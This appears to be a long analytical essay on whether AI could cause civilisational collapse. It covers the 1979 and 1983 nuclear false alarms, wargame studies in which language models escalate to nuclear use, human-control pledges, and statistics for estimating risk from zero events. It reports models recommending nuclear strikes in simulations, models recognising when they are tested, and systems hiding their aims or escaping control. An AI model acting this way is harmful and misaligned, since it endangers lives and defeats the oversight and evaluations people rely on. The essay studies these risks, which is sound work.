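If one person died for every two drones, as Aguirre assumes, 2 million drones would kill a million people, the threshold Maas and colleagues use for a global catastrophe. Ukraine's drones killed far fewer, because most can fly only a few tens of kilometres, soldiers jam them and hide from them, and many attack equipment or miss. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide, so swarms would have to be enormously larger, or carry something like a biological weapon, to cause a collapse by killing alone.

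### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Machines would more clearly be the cause of a war if they started one that nobody had chosen. Two Cold War false alarms nearly led to a nuclear war of this kind, according to a common account. Both involved automated systems but no modern AI.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. So did screens at the Pentagon, its reserve command centre and the headquarters of the US bomber force. Officers called an emergency conference to assess the threat. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and about ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president was to command a nuclear war, without him on board. Meanwhile, officers checked data directly from the warning satellites and called the radar stations. None had detected a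 launch, and after about six minutes the officers concluded that the attack was not real. Investigators found that test data simulating a Soviet attack had entered the live warning system. The air force later built a separate site for such tests, but in June 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip caused another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines.

The Soviet false alarm came at a worse moment, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from a new network of warning satellites. A siren sounded, and the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether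 the attack was real. He did not trust the new satellites, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The staff who watched the satellite images could also see no missile exhaust. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about half sure. About 15 minutes later, when real missiles would have come within range of ground radar, the radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

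Neither machine could launch a weapon, so a war would have required several more human decisions. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov's warning would have led to a Soviet launch even if he had passed it on as genuine, because commanders would have waited for radar confirmation. The two incidents are therefore weaker evidence of a near-war than the common account implies. They are better evidence that human control worked because people in both cases had a few minutes, data from a second source and some reason to doubt the machine.

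AI could improve or weaken each of these protections. A better program might have recognised reflected sunlight and never sounded Petrov's siren. But a program that merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment could leave an officer with no independent source to check it against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may also shorten the time available to respond. Maas and colleagues consider AI combined with nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms, because nuclear weapons already exist in sufficient numbers. They cite an estimate that the US war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone, about 9 per cent of the world's population at the time. Researchers disagree about whether a nuclear war could kill everyone, but a collapse would require far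 fewer deaths.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have run simulations in which language models govern real or invented countries, to see whether they would escalate a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with five models, all now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 days. Every day each copy wrote down its private reasoning and then picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the results. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran every model ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

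No model's score fell significantly over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 escalated most among the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In runs that started from peace, its average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21 per cent of the actions of those four models, but about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and noted that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results.

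Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version of the game with a single small model, Mistral-7B, ten times per setting. When they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting, the model's average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48 per cent. Some escalation remained in every setting. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if such a short instruction can remove most of the escalation, a careless one might put it back.

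The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Pairs of models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the opponent's choice for that turn. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, without telling the opponent.

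At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of a strategic attack on the opponent's homeland occurred in 76 per cent. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

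GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in some conditions may not be restrained in others. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which real country the model was advising. This produced 9,514 questions, which they put to eight models five times each. On the escalation questions, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. The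 average share was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' actual policies. A model gave the same answer on all five attempts at an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

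The rates of nuclear use in these experiments look contradictory, partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Experiment | Models | Runs | Nuclear attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | At most 0.21% of actions for four models, about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 | 10 per setting | About 0.25% of actions at the standard setting, none with the de-escalation prompt |
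| Payne | 3 | 21 games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |

Each game gives the models many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games. Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent who was also escalating. Some of their instructions described a risk-tolerant leader or an opportunity that might not come again.

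Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games produce data on language models, not on how people behave in a nuclear crisis. Military planners use wargames to study human judgement under pressure, which a game without people cannot do. They also offer an explanation for the models' escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements. A model trained on these texts would learn the exaggeration too.

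This is a convincing objection to using the results to forecast what presidents or generals would do. It has less force if the question is how a model would behave as an adviser, because then the model's own tendencies matter most. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) points out that such comparisons are still scarce. None of the four experiments in the table included a human commander who could reject the model's advice, and none tested a system that a military actually uses. The experiments show that models can recommend nuclear escalation and that their advice can change when someone repeats the question, but not how often officers would follow that advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that officers who come to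 rely on a model may carry out its proposals with little thought, which is what the Israeli officers described in Gaza.

### Commitments to human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle for the United States and China.

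Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. After returning, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

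A person's part in a decision can be slight, as when an officer approves a name after 20 seconds, or substantial, as when Petrov had other evidence and the authority to overrule the machine. The pledges on nuclear weapons cover the decision to launch, but not necessarily the warnings and recommendations that reach the person deciding. A president could therefore keep full control of the order and still base it on a false assessment written by a machine.

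Other governments would also struggle to check whether a state had kept its word. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no one can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Some states may even see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because leaders have less room to back down. The commitments are still useful because they give officials a reason to reject an automated launch system. But they are political promises, and their value in a crisis depends on how each state has built its warning and command systems.

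### When a war would count as a collapse caused by AI

For a war to count as a collapse caused by AI, all of the following would have to be true:

- The damage was wide enough and lasted long enough to count as a collapse, unlike that of the Second World War.
- Without something an AI system did, the war would not have begun or would have stayed too small to have that effect.
- The AI system did more than carry out a decision that people had already made to fight on that scale.
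- Older software, or human staff doing the same job, would probably not have produced the same result.

Sienicki and Sienicki's point that each step needs its own evidence applies here too. Proof that an AI system fired the first shot would not explain why the war spread or why nobody could rebuild afterwards. None of the recent wars meets these conditions. The war in Ukraine has lasted for years and killed hundreds of thousands of people, but its main cause is Russia's decision to invade, and the Ukrainian state still functions. If a government decided to start a nuclear war and used AI to choose the targets, civilisation might collapse, but AI would have been a tool for carrying out a human decision.

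A false alarm could meet all four. Suppose an AI warning system mistakes a scientific rocket for a nuclear attack and sends the president a confident assessment without the raw data. The president has six minutes to decide and orders a launch, the other side retaliates, and famine and the loss of governments follow across several continents. If an officer with separate radar data would have caught the mistake, the AI system initiated the collapse. The collapse would also not have happened without the president's order, and whether the AI system was the main cause would depend on how much real choice the president had. Investigators would need the system's logs, the original sensor data and testimony from the people in the room to settle that, and a war of that size could destroy all three.

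## What the absence of past cases can and cannot show

No AI system has brought down a civilisation, by accident or in war. The absence of an event is evidence against a risk to the extent that, if the risk were real, the event would probably have happened by now and somebody would have noticed. People go too far when they treat the lack of past cases as proof that the danger is imaginary, or dismiss it with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

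The mathematician John D. Cook (2011) illustrates this with two animals. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence that dodos are extinct. Scientists believed that the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. People were much more likely to meet a surviving dodo, a large, flightless bird on one small island, than a coelacanth, which lives in deep water where few people had looked.

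A sudden collapse caused by AI would be hard to miss, but slow damage to institutions could go unnoticed. Suppose AI had a 10 per cent chance each year of starting such damage, and researchers had a one in five chance of recognising it. They would then have about a 2 per cent chance of recording a case in any year, and a 92 per cent chance of recording none in four years, even though the risk was high. The calculations below therefore apply only to a collapse that everyone would notice.

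### Estimating a risk from zero events

Surgeons face this problem when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication can still occur after a clean record, and recommended a simple formula for the highest risk compatible with that record.

If the risk of a collapse is p each year, independent of earlier years, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n above about 30, this is approximately 3/n. The true risk could still be higher than the bound, but the probability of n years without a collapse would then have been below 5%.

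The bound gives only an upper limit on p. To get a single best estimate, statisticians also need a starting assumption about p, called a prior. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2) for the next year, as if the record contained two extra years, one with the event and one without. The Jeffreys prior, devised by the twentieth-century statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It adds only half an extra year of each kind, so its estimate is 0.5/(n + 1).

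AI has gone four years without causing a civilisational collapse if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or seventy if we count from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name.

| Estimate of the yearly risk | Formula | Four quiet years | Seventy quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 53% | 4.2% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 17% | 1.4% |
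| Jeffreys estimate | 0.5/(n + 1) | 10% | 0.7% |

The choice of starting date changes every shorter-term estimate by a factor of more than ten. Over the next ten years, Laplace's rule gives a 67 per cent chance of a collapse if the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and 12 per cent if it starts with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956.

The figures for the four-year period are high because four years is a very short record, not because AI has shown signs of danger. The only information about AI in the formulas is the number of years without a collapse. The formulas would give the same 53 and 17 per cent for a harmless product that had been on sale for four years.

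A further weakness of Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50 per cent chance of the event in the first year, before there are any data. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson identified this as the main problem with using the rule to forecast when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. He replaced the 50 per cent with a much lower starting estimate based on other ambitious technologies. Doing the same for collapse greatly changes the result. Someone who starts with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and treats that estimate as if it came from one collapse in 1,000 years of observation, would lower it to 1 in 1,004 after four years without a collapse and to 1 in 1,070 after seventy. The result then depends almost entirely on the starting estimate, and very little on the number of years without a collapse.

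Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that supposedly neutral priors are least neutral when the event has never happened. After ten trials without an event, the 95 per cent ceiling on its probability can be anywhere from almost zero to 24 per cent, depending on which standard prior the statistician picks. They recommend basing the prior on whatever else is known. In one example, a dye for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The 3/n formula puts the ceiling for the new dye at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues start from the old dye's record and get a ceiling of 0.11 per cent and a best estimate of 0.02 per cent.

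They also warn against using the ceiling as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the ceiling for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder, while using the best estimate gave 5.3 per cent, so the ceiling made her danger look smaller. A government that used the 53 per cent ceiling as its estimate of AI risk would distort its decisions too, probably by taking money from work on dangers that are better understood.

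### Which years and which cases to count

The dye could be compared with an older product. AI has no obvious equivalent, so people have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases or years from which they take a frequency. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes starting the count when the event becomes significantly more likely. For example, a nuclear war between two countries was impossible until 1949, when a second country acquired nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule gives a yearly risk of 1.3 per cent based on the 77 years since then without such a war. Counting from the invention of writing would make the risk look tiny, but most of those years contain no information about nuclear war.

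By this standard, seventy years is too long for AI. The programs of the 1960s played draughts and solved algebra problems on a few laboratory computers, and they could not have brought down a civilisation however badly they failed. The years since ChatGPT are more relevant, but the systems released in that time differ widely in ability. If only the past year's models are similar enough to the ones that cause concern, n is 1, the ceiling is 95 per cent and Laplace's rule gives a third. Including earlier years makes the sample larger but less relevant, and no formula can determine how much relevance to give up.

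The cases could also be technologies instead of years. Suppose a historian lists 100 major technologies, from the plough to the aeroplane, and finds that none caused a civilisation to collapse within a century of its invention. The ceiling for the next technology would be about 3 per cent. A critic could reply that the list should include only technologies that can act without a person directing each step, and that list would be very short. Davidson's forecasts also depended on what he counted. His central estimate for human-level AI by 2036 rose from 4 to 15 per cent when he counted growth in computing power instead of calendar years.

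The length of a single trial also affects the estimate. Counting four quiet years as 48 quiet months raises Laplace's estimate for the coming year from 17 to 20 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a correction that makes the arithmetic consistent when the rule is applied to stretches of time, but people still have to choose when to start counting.

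### What four quiet years say about different risks

Another way to use the record is to state several possible risks and ask how well each one predicts it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains the rule for using it: new evidence shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. (Whether the rule holds for people who could only exist if no catastrophe had happened is a separate dispute.)

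The table compares three hypotheses about the years since ChatGPT, for someone who began by thinking them equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Probability of four quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 10% a year | 0.656 | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| The risk is 0.1% a year | 0.996 | 33.3% | 37.6% |
| The risk begins only above a capability that AI has not yet reached | 1 | 33.3% | 37.7% |

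Four years without a collapse are about 1.5 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 10 per cent, which is only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 29 such years for this likelihood ratio to reach 20. The record is much stronger evidence against extreme claims. If the risk were 50 per cent a year, the chance of four years without a collapse would be 1 in 16, so anyone who in 2022 expected a collapse almost immediately should now be much less confident.

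The record can barely distinguish a 0.1 per cent risk from a danger that has not yet begun, because we would expect no collapse so far in either case. More years without a collapse cannot count against the capability hypothesis until AI reaches the capability in question. Until then, each one makes the hypothesis slightly more probable by making the hypotheses that imply a present risk less probable. This is no reason to find it convincing, because the hypothesis that AI can never cause a collapse gains by the same proportion.

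Any estimate of the annual risk of collapse needs a start date, because only the years after that date can test it. If the risk had been 10 per cent a year for the past seventy years, the chance of seeing no collapse would have been about one in 1,600, so the record is strong evidence against a constant risk that high. It is much weaker evidence against a 10 per cent risk that began recently, and nobody claims that the draughts programs of the 1960s carried such a risk.

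### The argument for calm

Many earlier warnings of catastrophe were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because farmers adopted higher-yielding crops. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. In a 2015 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, the computer security specialist Dan Geer recalled that the public responded to years of warnings about a "digital Pearl Harbor" with "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now".

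Someone who has heard many false alarms has good reason to discount the next one. It is harder to say by how much, because lists of failed alarms leave out the warnings that came true, such as epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic in the years before Covid-19. Other alarms came to nothing because people acted on them. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and little went wrong. But countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so people still dispute how much of the work was necessary.

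The public's reply to Geer went further, claiming that each quiet day makes a disaster less likely ever to happen. This is partly true, because quiet years should lower a risk estimate that is only someone's current best guess. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises forecasters who treat a yearly probability as if it were known, like a coin's. A known risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance over a century. If 1 per cent is instead the average of the same kind of prior as Laplace's, the chance is 50 per cent. This adjustment is correct if the underlying risk stays the same, which is doubtful for cyberattacks, since attackers keep learning.

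A second reason for calm is that societies adapt. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and the futures exchange had an automatic pause ready before the flash crash. AI companies and governments have also begun to take precautions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. If such precautions improve faster than the danger grows, the yearly risk could fall even as AI becomes more capable.

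It is uncertain whether societies will adapt to AI in time. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major laws usually take years to draft and put into force. Most of the companies' precautions are voluntary, and outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them. Adaptation also depends on having mistakes to learn from. Aviation became safe after investigators had studied thousands of crashes, none of them large enough to end aviation. The same process could work for AI if it causes many moderate accidents before it can cause a very large one, but there will be few lessons to draw on if a very large one comes early.

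The third reason concerns the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that something unprecedented will happen should normally supply the evidence, since otherwise everyone would have to take every imaginable disaster seriously. This is a sensible rule about belief, and it also applies to people who confidently rule out a collapse, because "AI can never cause a collapse" is a sweeping claim about technology that nobody has built yet.

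The rule that people who warn of a danger must prove it is weaker as a guide to action, because societies often put the burden of proof on those who say something is safe. A drug company, for example, must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It notes that industries used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985.

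Those precedents apply only partly to civilisational collapse caused by AI. By 1965 researchers had already compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers in very large groups, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. No comparable data exist on AI and collapse. The history is a good reason to distrust companies that call for more research into their own products, but it does not show that the research will confirm what critics expect.

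### The argument for concern

People who worry about AI reply that a constant yearly risk is a poor assumption for a technology that keeps improving. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of collapse was 0.1 per cent in the first year after ChatGPT and has doubled every year since. Four years without a collapse would still have been 98.5 per cent likely, almost the same as with a constant risk of 0.1 per cent, so we cannot tell from the record so far which pattern is right. Over the next four years, however, the chance of a collapse would be 22 per cent if the risk kept doubling and 0.4 per cent if it stayed constant.

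The example shows that the risk could become high even after several quiet years, not that it is doubling. Four quiet years would be almost as likely if the risk were shrinking. If it had started at 10 per cent and halved each year as safeguards improved, the chance of four quiet years would have been 82 per cent. To tell whether the risk is growing or shrinking, people need evidence about what AI systems can do and how well the safeguards work.

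Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a danger without precedent. At the start of July 1945, nobody had ever destroyed a city with a single bomb. Laplace's rule, applied to 5,000 years of recorded history, would have put the chance of it happening in the following year at about 0.02 per cent. By 9 August the United States had destroyed two cities this way. Some physicists had better evidence than the historical record. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, had calculated that a bomb might need only a small amount of one form of uranium.

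This example is easy to pick with hindsight, but most feared inventions never arrived. In the 1930s British officials also worried about death rays, and the Air Ministry reportedly offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with one at 100 yards. In 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins calculated that a radio beam would need far too much power to harm anyone, and suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead. Neither weapon had a precedent, and physics showed which one was a real danger.

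Physicists in 1940 could estimate how much uranium a chain reaction needed, even though their first figures were too low. AI research has no comparable theory, so nobody can calculate how capable an AI system would have to be to bring down a civilisation, or whether any level of capability would be enough. The nuclear example therefore supports looking for a mechanism instead of relying on the record of past cases, but it gives no reason to think anyone will find one.

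The other main reason for concern is that some losses cannot be undone. Hospitals could wait for evidence about the Therac-25 because, although six patients were terribly harmed, medicine carried on and could learn from the accidents. Waiting for a first case is a much worse policy when that case is a collapse. On this view, even a small risk can matter a great deal. If a collapse would kill 800 million people, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent means an average of 800,000 deaths a year.

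But the 0.1 per cent in that calculation is an assumption, and it needs independent support. Anyone could make an imaginary danger look urgent in the same way, by giving it a small probability and a huge death toll. Precautions can also do irreversible harm. If a rule delayed a useful medical system by five years, people would die whom the system could have saved. A collapse, unlike extinction, also leaves survivors who might rebuild. Irreversible losses justify acting on weaker evidence than usual, but people still need some evidence of how the disaster would happen.

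### When a prediction of silence cannot be tested

Years without a disaster cannot refute the claim that AI will become dangerous only above some future capability. That is convenient for the claim's defenders, but it doesn't make the claim unscientific. Engineers can correctly predict that a bridge will hold every lorry up to 40 tonnes and fail under one of 60. Their prediction is testable because they have named the weight and can measure bending and cracking at lower weights.

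The claim that AI will become dangerous once it passes some threshold of capability is testable if its defenders say which capability they mean, how to measure it, and how soon they would expect trouble once AI has it. If they choose a new threshold each time AI passes the old one without a disaster, the claim becomes unfalsifiable. Suppose someone says in 2026 that AI will be dangerous once it can run a company for a month without help. If AI systems do this for several years without a disaster, that person can reasonably move the threshold to a year, but should also become less confident that any threshold exists.

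An example shows how much the absence of a collapse should change a person's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could never cause a collapse, and divides the other 50 per cent equally among five possible thresholds at which it would become dangerous. Suppose also that the risk of collapse is 50 per cent a year once AI passes the true threshold. If AI passes the lowest of the five and two years go by without a collapse, the person's probability that a dangerous threshold exists should fall only from 50 to 46 per cent. If AI passes all five at two-year intervals and there has still been no collapse two years after the last, it should fall to about 6 per cent.

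Defenders of the opposite view can also protect it from evidence. They can blame the user for every harmful incident, or say that the system involved was not really AI. They can then accept nothing short of an actual collapse as proof, which would come too late to be of much use.

Researchers can also gather evidence about a capability threshold before AI reaches it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Their review covered research published before December 2025, and developers have released more capable models since. The judgement is useful mainly because researchers can repeat it with each new generation of models. This makes it easier to check the claim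 that danger lies above a certain capability than it would be from the absence of past cases alone.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before such questions are settled, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, which can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

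The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the dilemma to loss of control. It warned that waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for the necessary technical work, at least if AI progress is extremely rapid and systems often hide their real aims. It also told policymakers to consider the costs of preparation and the possibility that the danger never materialises. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a passage from that edition which adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make the risk impossible to reduce.

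Evidence is delayed partly because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent researchers cannot afford to repeat the work. Tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in use. For risks from future capabilities, the evidence consists mostly of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The absence of past cases is less reassuring when the people best placed to notice early signs have commercial reasons not to publish them.

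Which mistake would be worse for a government to make depends partly on money. Suppose a collapse would cost $100 trillion, which is less than one year of the world's economic output. A precaution costing $10 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly risk of collapse by 1 in 10,000. Four years without a collapse are almost equally likely whether the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 (99.6 per cent) or 1 in 10,000 (99.96 per cent), so the record cannot show whether the risk is large enough for the precaution to pay for itself.

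Some measures are worth taking under either assumption because they produce evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they list 15 goals for this. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do substantially more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests encouraging insurance, so that companies have a financial reason to prevent harm. Insurance could work for moderate accidents, which produce claims data, but it would not work for a collapse, since insurers would have no past cases to base prices on and might not survive to pay claims.

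Another approach is to decide in advance what would trigger stronger measures, through what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then" commitments. A developer promises, for example, to tighten security if tests find that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons. Several companies went further in 2025 and added safeguards without waiting for proof that their models could do this, because their tests could not rule it out. This approach lets developers act before a first disaster, but only if tests detect the dangerous capability in time. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so even a clean test result can be misleading.

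## Whether survivors see a misleadingly safe past

Any estimate based on years without a disaster assumes that someone would have survived to record one. This assumption fails for disasters that kill everyone, because only people whose ancestors escaped such a disaster can look back. Some researchers conclude that the past looks safer than it was. If they are right, the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence of safety than the calculations for zero events suggest.

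### The anthropic shadow

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered disasters that would destroy a whole planet or more. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not by itself show that such disasters are very rare, because observers always find themselves on a planet that has escaped. If vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would still see a long history without such a disaster.

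*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the argument to disasters that people might survive, such as a supervolcanic eruption. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers. The paper reused an example from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007), in which a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in any period of a million years and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption.

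In a hypothetical group of 1,000 planets like this, the volcano erupts on 500 during one period, and people survive on 50 of those. Nothing happens on the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50 have an eruption in their records. The survivors' records therefore show a frequency of 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5 because the true chance is 50 per cent.

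If p is the chance of an eruption and q the chance of surviving one, the expected frequency among survivors is pq/(1 − p + pq). The top of the fraction is the chance of an eruption that people survive, and the bottom is the chance that people survive the period, with or without an eruption. The deadlier the eruption, the further the frequency among survivors falls below the true chance. With p at 50 per cent and q at 1 per cent, the frequency in survivors' records would be about 50 times too low. With q at zero, every surviving planet would have an empty record, however often the volcano erupted elsewhere. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should have any confidence in historical estimates of the chance of events certain to kill everyone.

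In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators would not set off vacuum decay, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon with far more energy for 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be alive to notice if vacuum decay had destroyed them. They say this bias applies only to risks that people estimate mainly from the Earth's own record. Astronomers can watch stars explode in other galaxies, for example, so their estimates of that danger depend much less on the Earth's history.

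### Why survival is itself evidence

Thomas argues that the calculation is correct but answers the wrong question. It describes the records survivors would have if the chance of an eruption were known to be 50 per cent, whereas real survivors know their record and want to work out the chance.

Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They know that q is 10 per cent and want to work out whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The table gives the probability of their evidence under each hypothesis.

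| Observation | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | The higher, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both of these | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower, by 72 to 1 |
| A coin with this chance of heads lands heads once in 11 flips | 0.54% | 39% | The lower, by 72 to 1 |

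Surviving for so long is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Among survivors, finding any eruption in the record points towards a higher chance of eruptions, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, these leave odds of 72 to 1, the same as for someone counting heads on a coin, whose survival isn't at stake. The two effects cancel, so the survivors can treat the frequency in their record as an ordinary estimate.

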